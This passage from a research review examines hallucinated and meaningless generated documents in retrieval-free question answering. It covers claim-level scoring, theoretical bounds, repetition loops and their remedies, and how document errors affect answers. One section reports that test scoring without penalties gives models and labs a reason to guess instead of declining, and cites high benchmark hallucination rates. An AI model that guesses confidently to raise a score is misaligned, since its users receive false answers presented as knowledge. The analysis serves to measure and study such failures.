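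Even here the answer key has a problem. It accepts "Benny or Barb", but Benny dies in the first episode and Barb doesn't disappear until the second. The retrieval system in the comparison answered "Barb", based on a Wikipedia passage that dates her death only to "early in the season".

Another document that Yu and colleagues label a hallucination names the Virginia Declaration of Rights, which George Mason drafted in 1776, as the first declaration of human rights. Their answer key lists the Cyrus Cylinder, an ancient clay object, which is an odd answer because the question asked who wrote the declaration. The Wikipedia passage they quote attributes the cylinder's status as the first declaration to Iran's government before the revolution, and historians could reasonably pick something else. The document's claim is therefore disputed more than false. Bang and colleagues would not call it a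 hallucination as long as some training text supports it.

In the last printed case, the question is who played the judge in *Good Will Hunting*. The document names Robert Sean Leonard and adds, correctly, that he played Dr. James Wilson in *House*. James P. Flynn played the judge. GenRead's final answer was Alan Arkin, who does not appear in the printed document. Perhaps another of the ten documents named him, which would mean that the model made up different answers in different documents.

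### How the unit changes the rate

The *Stranger Things* document contains about five claims: Will Byers is a character in the series, he dies in the first episode, the Demogorgon kills him, the Demogorgon is a monster, and it comes from the Upside Down. Three are true, so the claim-level error rate is 40%, but at the document level the whole document counts as hallucinated.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this kind of splitting a standard procedure. A language model breaks a text into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each. A person or a model then checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia:

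score = claims that the source supports / all claims

Later methods also split a text into claims, but they check and score the claims differently. SAFE, from Google, checks each claim with web searches. Its score also depends on whether the text contains enough supported claims, since otherwise one safe sentence would get full marks. The LongWiki test in *HalluLens* asks for long answers on the subjects of Wikipedia articles. On this test, Bang and colleagues found support for 71% of GPT-4o's claims, 57% of Llama-3.1-405B's and 38% of Mistral-Nemo's.

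An unsupported claim may still be true, because the source may not cover it. The score also depends on how the text is split into claims. If a splitter skips the claim that Will is a character and treats "a monster from the Upside Down" as one claim, the *Stranger Things* document has one true claim in three instead of three in five. Padding also raises the score. Adding twenty obviously true claims to a document with one false claim in twenty halves its error rate without making it safer to use.

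To get from claims to documents, the calculation is the same as for ten documents per question. With m claims, each wrong with probability p independently of the others, the share of documents with at least one error is

1 − (1−p)^m

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

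An error rate of 1% per claim sounds excellent, but at 20 claims it means that 18% of documents contain a false statement.

A document-level rate of 4% would allow only one wrong claim in about 490 if each document made 20 claims, or one in 150 if each made six, roughly the number in the *Deadpool* sentence. That is hard to believe of the model in the audit. In the results that Liao and colleagues list, a T5 of the same size answers only 28.5% of Natural Questions correctly from memory. GPT-4o is a far stronger model, and more than a quarter of its LongWiki claims lacked support. LongWiki is a different test, and a document can avoid errors by not giving an answer, but the gap between these results and one wrong claim in 150 is very wide. A judge who checked every claim would probably not have arrived at 4%, so the figure more plausibly counts documents with a conspicuous falsehood.

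Claims in real documents are not independent, which can raise or lower the share of documents that contain a false claim. Once a document wrongly says that Will died, the model has to say who killed him, so one mistake produces two false claims. If 1% of claims are false, anywhere from 1% to 20% of 20-claim documents could contain at least one false claim, depending on how much the errors cluster.

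The formula also assumes that all claims are equally difficult. Suppose that 19 claims in a document are always right and the other, say a date, is wrong 20% of the time. The average error rate is still 1% per claim, but 20% of documents contain an error. Generated documents are probably closer to this example, with genres and nationalities nearly always right and most of the errors in names, dates and numbers, which are also what people ask about. Researchers have used a framework called CONNER to measure how error rates also vary with the rarity of the topic and the length of the document.

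### Facts that appear only once

According to a theorem that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, even a model trained only on true statements would write some false ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem and disputes one of its assumptions. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which don't follow from any rule. For example, a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison, but it can't work out that *The Shining* came out in 1977.

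The argument has three steps:

1. Count the facts that occur exactly once in the training data and divide by the number of documents. This monofact rate estimates how often a new true document would state a fact that the training data lack. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is that removing a random document from the data would remove its fact entirely if no other document stated it.
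2. Assume that the model is calibrated, so that the probabilities it gives to groups of statements match how often such statements really occur. If 20% of new true documents state unseen facts, the model must then put about 20% of its probability on unseen statements.
3. The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements.

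The exact version subtracts some corrections:

hallucination rate ≥ μ − c − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

Here μ is the monofact rate, c is the calibration error, s measures how heavily false statements outnumber true ones, and N is the number of training documents. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If 200,000 of a million documents each state a fact found nowhere else, μ is 0.20. With a calibration error of 0.03, s = 20 and δ = 0.05, the term with s is negligible and the last term is about 0.005. So with 95% probability, at least 16% of the model's statements will be false.

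Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states one fact, that the training data contain no falsehoods, that false statements exponentially outnumber true ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues reject the last assumption, at least for science. If it held, no learning method could discover anything, because an unseen statement would almost never be true. They propose that there is a frontier of unseen statements that the data make plausible but neither prove nor rule out. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates them will make, on average, one discovery per hallucination.

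They tested the idea by training models from two open-weight families on materials science and gene regulation data with different monofact rates. More monofacts led to more discoveries. This is good evidence that unseen statements aren't all hopeless guesses, but it helps little with the cast of a film, because almost any actor could have played the judge, whereas regularities in chemistry narrow down the candidates.

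Calibration is the weaker assumption in practice. The bound falls by the full amount of the calibration error, so in the example a model with an error of 0.20 has no guaranteed minimum hallucination rate. Developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure, which breaks calibration in this sense and can reduce false statements. The theorem also describes a model that generates statements without a prompt, whereas GenRead's documents respond to a question, and the questions people search for are often about facts that appear many times in the training data. The monofact rate therefore doesn't predict how many generated documents will be wrong, but it does explain why errors should concentrate on rare facts.

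### Too little memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that a model can hallucinate even when it doesn't have to guess about unseen facts. In the paper's setting, the model has seen every fact that counts as true and may reject everything else, so it would make no errors if it remembered its training data perfectly. The paper examines which errors remain when the model's memory is too small for that.

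The model receives a statement and returns its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the statement is one of the facts. The facts are chosen at random from a much larger set of plausible statements, with no pattern for the model to exploit. Log-loss penalizes errors, and the penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Guo and Li prove that the minimum memory per fact equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of confidences for facts and the distribution for false statements, which measures, in bits, how sharply the model separates the two.

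The best use of limited memory turns out to be lopsided. The model gives every fact the same high confidence and gives most false statements a confidence of zero. But it gives a share q of the false statements exactly the same confidence as the facts, and q depends only on the memory:

bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 10 bits per fact, one false statement in 1,024 passes for a fact. If every fact has a million plausible false alternatives, nearly 1,000 of them pass. Reducing that number to about one takes 20 bits per fact.

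Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because these false statements score as high as the facts. Designing a system to forget some facts does help. Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions implies that a system with 10 bits of memory per fact that rejects half of all facts could wrongly accept only about one false statement in four million. Eliminating false acceptances would take unlimited memory as the set of plausible statements grows, unless the system rejected everything.

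Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and some false strings did get the same high confidence as true ones. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers. To separate true numbers from false ones, it used 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. The book numbers have some structure, so the assumption of random selection may be less restrictive than it looks. However, these models judged statements they were given, and the theorem doesn't cover how a model chooses what to write.

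Another fair objection is that modern models have plenty of room for facts. Guo and Li reply that only part of a model's capacity is available for any family of facts, because training favours language and reasoning skills. The objection is weaker for small models. Guo and Li's small networks stored about two bits per weight. At that rate, the T5 in the audit could hold about 1.5 billion bits, which is less than one bit for each word in the 21 million Wikipedia passages used for dense retrieval. For the largest models, limited memory is a less convincing explanation of errors about well-documented subjects. In the *Empty Shelves* experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested but often failed to recall them.

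### Scoring that rewards guessing

Neither theorem explains why a model that is unsure doesn't say so. Part of the reason may be how tests are scored. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, argues that when tests don't penalize wrong answers, models and the labs that train them have a reason to attempt every question.

Let r be the chance that a guess is right. Under exact match, a guess scores r points on average and declining scores zero, so any guess that might be right is better than declining. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess scores r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 on average, which is positive only when r is above one half. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing is better only when r is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% for a penalty of three points.

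Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4o declined to answer 4% of the short Wikipedia questions and answered 53% correctly, while Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% and answered 32% correctly. Their results imply that GPT-4o got 43% of all questions wrong and Llama 12%. GPT-4o ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, Llama scores 20 points per 100 questions and GPT-4o scores 9.

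This is an argument about incentives, not a theorem. It assumes that labs train or select models for high scores on such tests. It can't be the full explanation if the theorems are right, because they predict false statements even without tests. But training does affect guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that on its knowledge test, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A drop that large suggests that much of the earlier guessing was avoidable.

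GenRead's prompt gives a model even less room to decline than a quiz question does. It is a request for a background document, with no instructions for when the model has nothing to put in it.

### Current rates and their denominator

That knowledge test is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The main score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves refusals neutral. The test also has a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

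wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not comparable with September's. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

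A model can have a high rate and still know more than its rivals. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what happened to all the questions for two leading models:

| Share of all questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or not attempted | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it guesses on most of the rest. Carbon usually declines instead, so its main score is higher, at 54 against 46. The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 50%, which is 30 wrong answers out of the 60 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 30 wrong, but out of 35, so the rate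 rises to 86%.

Argon's 4% is therefore not comparable to the 4% of documents that Liao and colleagues marked as hallucinated. Their denominator is all the documents in the sample, including those on questions the model could answer. Argon gave short answers to difficult questions and could decline, while T5 had to write a document every time. To compare the models, someone would have to collect background documents from both on the same questions and check every claim.

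## Meaningless output and repetition loops

Meaningless output gives the reader nothing to use, whereas a hallucinated document makes a claim that someone could look up. Meaningless output may repeat the same words, combine words that don't fit together, or consist of fluent but empty sentences. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes bad output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as text that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops".

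"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" compares two ways of having GPT-2 continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Searching for the most probable continuation produced text that named the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México again and again. Drawing each word at random according to its probability produced text about Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge" and a professor called Chuperas Omwell.

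Repetition across several documents on the same question is a different problem from repetition within one document. If ten documents all give the same account, each is readable, but the last nine add little, so the set covers fewer possible answers. Varied prompts reduce this repetition. In results that Liao and colleagues reproduce, varied prompts raised GenRead's exact-match score with a 770-million-weight reader from 40.3% to 43.5% on Natural Questions, by 2.4 points on TriviaQA, and by 2.0 points on WebQuestions.

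### The audit's two examples

Liao and colleagues classed 6% of documents as meaningless (95% interval 2.8–12.5%), describing them as text "such as repeated values". The one example they print, for the question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, is "The Nobel Prize is not a prize in itself." It is grammatical and repeats only the word "prize", so it belongs with the fluent but empty sentences rather than the repetition loops.

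One could also class it as a hallucination, since the Nobel Prize is a prize. Liao and colleagues did class the *Deadpool* document as a hallucination. That document also fails to answer its question, but it contains several checkable facts about a film. Because the one example doesn't match the description, we can't tell how many of the six documents were loops, so the 6% can't be used as a loop rate.

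Liao and colleagues print a document on the painter Henri Matisse to show how much information a short document can hold, but its first half is badly garbled. It mentions an "attack of appendic" and continues "to become an deeply disappointing his". The second half is fluent and covers Matisse's birthplace, his law studies and his first paintings.

T5 probably learned to write this way from training on compressed passages, although Liao and colleagues don't discuss it. The garbled half follows Matisse's Wikipedia article closely, with words and parts of words missing. Where the article says that he decided to become an artist, to his father's disappointment, the document leaves out "artist" and "father". It gives the year 1891 as "19", as would happen if a program treated each digit as a separate piece and deleted two of them. The garbled half also begins in the middle of the sentence where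 the smooth half breaks off, as if the two came from neighbouring 100-word passages in reverse order. A model that was breaking down would be unlikely to produce such tidy deletions.

That explains the garbling, but the garbled text can still mislead. A reader can find the birthplace, but "In 19 he returned to study art" could easily suggest the wrong century. A judge could rate this document as sound or as half meaningless, depending on how much garbling they accept.

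### Measuring repetition

Loops are the easiest of the three faults to measure. A common measure, rep-n, is the share of n-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one:

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences) / (number of all n-word sequences)

An invented document might read, "Ada Lind was a Danish chemist. She won the prize in 1931. She won the prize in 1931. She won the prize in 1931." If punctuation doesn't count, it has 24 words and 21 four-word sequences. Only 12 of those sequences are different, so rep-4 is 1 − 12/21, or 43%. For comparison, *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) measured a rep-4 of 0.28% in Wikipedia text written by people and 32.64% in text from a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia.

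Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, instead measure how much of the text the most frequent pattern takes up:

coverage = (occurrences of the pattern × words in the pattern) / words in the text

In the invented document, "She won the prize" occurs three times, so this four-word pattern covers 3 × 4 / 24 = 50% of the text. With six-word patterns, the whole repeated sentence counts, and coverage is 75%. Lee and colleagues count an output as repetitive if repeated segments make up most of it. By that standard, the invented document is borderline with four-word patterns and clearly repetitive with six-word ones.

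Different criteria for repetition can give very different rates. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model converted to work on bytes. It reports that 46% of one version's answers contained a repeated eight-token sequence. Under a stricter criterion, which counted only loops and whole repeated sentences, the rate was 4–6%. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly. An eight-token repeat can be harmless, as when a document mentions an institution's full name twice.

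A criterion can also be too strict for short documents. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. This threshold is sensible for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, but in a 280-token document like the one on Matisse, it would miss even a loop that filled the whole text if the repeated unit were longer than 13 tokens.

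Rep-2 can also fail to detect repetition in numbered lists. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest of four open-weight Gemma 4 models from Google to list the 88 constellations. In one output, the first 47 entries were mostly right, but every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". Because the numbers keep changing, no two-word sequence in "48. Volans; 49. Volans; 50. Volans" occurs twice, and rep-2 is zero. Their detector therefore strips the numbers before comparing lines. This output is also only partly meaningless, because its first half is usable despite the 40 false entries in the second.

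### How a loop starts and keeps going

Greedy decoding, which GenRead used for its single documents, always takes the most probable next token. Beam search, which produced the string of Mexican universities, keeps several partial texts and looks for the most probable complete text. The long texts with the highest probabilities tend to be generic and repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues found that people, by contrast, regularly choose words to which a model assigns lower probability.

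Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million weights, about the size of the T5 in the audit, on Wikipedia articles. Given the start of an article about a lunar crater, the model used greedy decoding to write "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and then repeated the sentence at least nine more times. Immediate repeats of a whole sentence make up only about 0.02% of its human-written training text.

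To find out why, Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence such as "I love oranges" by hand and recorded the probability of each word in the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words. The probability rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

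Chen and Wang (2026) show in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that the chance a loop continues is the product of the probabilities of each next word in it. If the repeated sentence has ten words and each has a probability of 0.9, the chance of ten more copies is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. At 0.999 per word, the chance is 90%. A moderate rise in the probability of each word can therefore turn a brief repetition into a loop that runs to the length limit.

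Some decoding rules can make it impossible for a model to leave a repetition loop. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, which draws at random from the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. This removes the unlikely words that led to the text about Bolivian cattle. But if p is 0.9 and the next word of a loop has a probability of 0.93, that word is the only candidate left. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models. With p at 0.9, 71–100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under unrestricted sampling.

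Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, parts of the network that match the current word with an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of the word that followed it. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed a related change in looping models, in which some of the components that weight earlier text concentrate on a narrow stretch of the most recent words, which by then contains only the loop.

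Copying is normally useful. Li and colleagues sorted 300 examples of repeated word pairs in Wikipedia text. Almost half were grammatical, about a quarter were tied to the subject of the text, and the rest were fixed expressions such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrences from GPT-2, its predictions got noticeably worse only for the words tied to the subject. A document on Matisse has to repeat "Matisse", so a model that copies names will predict such documents better.

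### Training data or the trained network

Li and colleagues argue that repetition in the training data is the underlying cause. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by repetitiveness, split each collection into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, amplifying the repetition more than tenfold.

A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Repeated words were randomly hidden from the model during training, so that it could rely on them less. On Wikipedia text, this cut rep-4 from 32.64% to 2.14%, while hiding the same number of random words only reduced it to 22.66%. Hiding repeated words also made the model worse at predicting real text, as expected if copying is useful.

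The result helps explain why modern chat models loop less than GPT-2 did. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on two sets of instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, 48% of the two-word sequences in its output were repeats. The share was 15% after training on the less repetitive set and 54% after training on the more repetitive one, which they built from Wikipedia.

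The rival account is that the trained network, including its copying circuits, causes the loops. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models with a test that gives a model two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, keeps only the last two tokens, and repeats. The test measures how many of 96 random starts end with one token repeating forever.

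Models trained on the same public text collection, the Pile, gave very different results. Pythia-160M ended in such a trap from 43% of starts and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, although both have the same general design and come from the same laboratory. The difference held across sizes, with figures of at least 36% for all four Pythia models tested and at most 5% for all three GPT-Neo models. A line break was the most common end point for all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models, so these models differ mainly in whether the line break then repeats.

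So the training data and the size of a model don't fully determine the outcome in this test. Vera Zúñiga cautions that the test covers two tokens at a time, that nine tokens of ordinary context can change a model's result, and that nobody has shown that the result predicts loops in generated text. The two families also differ in many training choices besides the data.

Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia with a version trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, and found almost no difference (46% against 43%). This result provides little evidence for or against Li and colleagues' theory, because the theory concerns repetition within a text, which removing duplicate documents doesn't change.

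Li and colleagues have the stronger evidence on cause, because they changed the training and measured the effect on generated text. But the two accounts are compatible. Repetitive text can teach a model to copy, and the details of the network and its training could then determine how easily it copies too much.

### Loops in recent models

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested several on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. At low temperature, a setting that makes the most probable tokens even more likely, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems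 (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of repetition loops. For example, the right next step might have a probability of 70% in the training data, and restating an earlier fact 30%. If a model hasn't learned to distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% evenly over all five, leaving 14% for each. Restating the fact is then the most probable option, so greedy decoding picks it every time. The same could happen in a background document when a model hasn't learned the next fact, though Pipis and colleagues did not test that.

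In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning switched on had the lowest loop rate, at 4.7%, and a small DeepSeek model had the highest, at 62%. On AIME problems, none of the models looped in more than 10% of cases. In loops made of sentences, the models restated the same ideas in different words before repeating themselves word for word.

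Duan and colleagues found no clear link between loops and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their own figures suggest that it depends on the family:

| Family | 7–8 billion weights | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 62.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 | 29.3% | 27.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 19.8% | 17.9% | 25.3% |

The DeepSeek models, which learned from a larger model's output, loop less as they get bigger. The others show no such trend.

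These tasks are very different from writing a short encyclopedia-style passage. Chen and Wang tested a more similar task, prose writing. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its responses to prose-writing prompts, but in 21% of its responses to prompts for structured output such as tables and lists. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. Loops are therefore probably uncommon in ordinary background documents from current models and more likely in documents that list episodes, albums or office-holders.

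### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to sample tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. Lee and colleagues had a Llama model continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 26.6% of the outputs were repetitive, compared with 5.9% under nucleus sampling. Changing two tokens where a loop began and then letting the model continue cut these rates to 10.8% and 0.7%, respectively. Removing parts of the network to save computing power raised the greedy rate to about 63%.

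Adding randomness has drawbacks. Pipis and colleagues call higher temperature a stopgap because it mostly stops the loops but doesn't fix the learning errors, and the small models still write much longer responses than their teacher. Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits persist even at a temperature of 1.0. They also point to earlier work linking high temperature to hallucination. In generated documents, a higher temperature could therefore reduce meaningless text but increase false text, which is harder to spot.

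Another approach lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but this also penalizes legitimate repetition. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong penalty of 1.30 on one Gemma model, 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. The model also began to write "I cannot help with thus" because the penalty had made "that" less likely. In a background document, the penalty could suppress the name that answers the question.

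*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents a more selective penalty, DRY, which applies only when a token would extend a sequence that has already occurred. The penalty grows with the length of the match. DRY protects formatting by not letting matches extend across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. Chen and Wang show that if a loop contains one of these marks every few tokens, the match stays short and the penalty stays too small to end the loop.

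Chen and Wang supplemented DRY's length-based repetition penalty with a count of how often the same continuation has occurred. Of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 looped until the length limit with DRY alone, and none did with the count added. But DRY itself lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, since derivations reuse the same expressions. Using the count without DRY's penalty restored the accuracy, and one output reached the length limit.

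Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove loops by editing the network. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, reversing the effect of one neuron eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 outputs they had used to choose the edit. On new prompts and random seeds, the same edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 outputs, because it fixed five and caused three new ones. Larger edits worked better. Across four models, the selected edits cut loops on new tests from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs, although most of the new prompts were rewordings of the old ones.

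Stopping a loop doesn't supply the fact the model was missing. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer outputs, the two larger edited models often corrected themselves endlessly instead, returning to an episode title they apparently couldn't recall. A training method removed all 181 detected loops from another model's outputs, but 113 of those outputs still ran to the length limit.

### What a program can check

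A program can easily search every document in a collection for loops, so there is no need to estimate their rate from a sample of 100. When people checked 81 outputs blind, Lazaridis and colleagues' detector had found 82% of the loops, and 88% of the outputs it flagged were real loops. The 88% figure would probably be lower in a collection where loops are rare, but a person can look through the flagged documents quickly.

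Incoherent text is harder to detect automatically. Holtzman and colleagues found that the model assigned lower probability to text from unrestricted sampling than to human writing. A program could flag documents with unusually low probability. It might well catch the garbled half of the Matisse document, but it might also flag a sound document full of rare names.

Neither check would catch the Nobel sentence. Its eight two-word sequences are all different, so its rep-2 is zero, and its wording is ordinary. The false film credits in the *Deadpool* document would pass too. A judge has to find faults like these, and needs reliable sources to recognize a false sentence and the original question to recognize an empty one. An auditor can therefore run the loop search on the whole collection and have people check only a random sample of the documents that pass.

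## What errors in a document do to the answer

Liao and colleagues infer from their hallucination rate of 4% that hallucinations matter little in their system. This is partly sound, because a false document can only affect the answer to its own question. If 4% of documents are false and the reader relies on every one of them, accuracy falls by at most 4 percentage points, or 9.8 points at the upper end of the confidence interval for their sample. But this limit covers only the documents labelled as hallucinated in the audit, and the system gets far more than 4% of its answers wrong.

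### Most wrong answers follow documents that passed

With one generated document per question, the 770-million-parameter version of the system answers 42.3% of Natural Questions correctly and fails on the other 57.7%. If the audit's rates apply to that dataset, hallucinated documents account for at most 4 of those 57.7 percentage points. Even if every meaningless document also led to a wrong answer, the two faults together would account for only 10 points.

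The hallucinated documents probably lower accuracy by less than 4 points. Without any document, the system answers 29.3% of the questions correctly. If it did equally well on the questions behind the hallucinated documents, deleting those documents would restore 4% × 29.3%, or 1.2 points. The actual gain may be smaller, because models tend to hallucinate where they lack the fact. Replacing the false documents with correct ones could restore up to 4 points.

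Faulty labels must explain part of the gap, since they accounted for 29 of the 51 rejected GenRead answers that Yu and colleagues sorted, but they can't explain all of it. The system scores 53.1% against the same answer key when it reads 30 retrieved passages instead of one generated document. So for at least 10.8% of the questions, the key accepts an answer that the system misses when it reads its own document.

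The audit doesn't show how much each of the other possible causes contributes. A document can be true and fluent without containing the answer, and the audit has no category for that. The reader can miss an answer that is there. Or the document may give a wrong name or date that the judge didn't check.

Comparing the system's answers with the audit's labels would not have settled much either, because there were only four hallucinated documents. Even if the system had got all four questions wrong, that would have been weak evidence, since four typical questions would all go wrong 11% of the time (0.577⁴).

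In another of their experiments, which used a version with 220 million weights, removing the document cut the score on Natural Questions from 40.1% to 23.9%. Leaving the document in the reader's input but hiding it from the network that generates the extra weights only cut the score to 38.9%. The document therefore helps mainly as text in the reader's input, and a reader that gains 16 points from its documents has no obvious protection when their contents are false.

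Keeping the question fixed and changing only the document measures the harm more cleanly. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) does this with the GRACE benchmark, which supplies facts that are right, missing, wrong, or mixed, so any change in the score comes from the supplied facts. The paper also describes a language model that took one answer from a joke in a forum thread and another from a satirical article. The model had the knowledge to reject both, but its answers gave no sign of this.

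### Six scores for a document

In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) evaluated both the documents and the resulting answers with CONNER, a set of automatic scores that need no human-written reference text. They used 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker tells the other about a subject.

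The documents came from DPR, the dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built, and from three language models: FLAN-T5 from Google (11 billion weights), LLaMA from Meta (65 billion) and ChatGPT, by which the paper means OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LLaMA was the reader in every case. CONNER scores four properties of the document and two effects on the answer:

- **Factuality.** A search program finds evidence for each sentence, and a second model judges whether the evidence supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The document's score can be the minimum, mean or maximum over its sentences, depending on how much error the auditor will tolerate.
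- **Relevance.** A ranking model trained on Bing searches rates how well the document matches the question.
- **Coherence.** The sentence score is high when a language model assigns high probability to the words. A separate model rates how well the sentences of a paragraph fit together.
- **Informativeness.** This score is high when a language model assigns *low* probability to the document, given the question. It rewards surprise whether or not the text is true, so "Chicago" scores higher than "Washington" as the capital of the United States.
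- **Helpfulness.** This is the effect of the document on the probability of the correct answer, compared with random documents.
- **Validity.** A model judges whether the reader's answer agrees with the accepted one. Unlike exact match, it can accept "PRC" for "China".

The formula for helpfulness is

max(0, 1 − loss with the document / average loss with random documents)

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. If the loss is 4 with random documents and 3 with the generated one, helpfulness is 0.25.

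These are the results for Natural Questions when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Source of the document | Supported by evidence | Contradicted | Relevance | Paragraph coherence | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by DPR | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 43.4% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 42.0% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 32.5% |

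ChatGPT's documents led to more valid answers than the retrieved passages did, despite a lower factuality score. But the retrieved passages were almost certain to score well on factuality, because they come from Wikipedia, as does most of the evidence used to check them. The evidence did not support 16% of ChatGPT's text, but most of that (13.6% of the text) was not contradicted either, so it was not necessarily false.

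The lead in valid answers is 6.5 points, and the margin of error is about 6 points if the two sets of answers count as separate samples. In the conversations, 59.8% of ChatGPT's responses were valid, compared with 61.5% for retrieval and 63.5% for LLaMA.

FLAN-T5's documents helped slightly less than random ones, yet almost a third of the answers LLaMA gave with them were valid. LLaMA probably answered many of these questions from memory. Chen, Deng and colleagues give no score for LLaMA without a document, so we can't tell how many of the valid answers in any row of the table depended on the text. Questions that LLaMA can answer without a document make the faults in a document look less harmful than they are.

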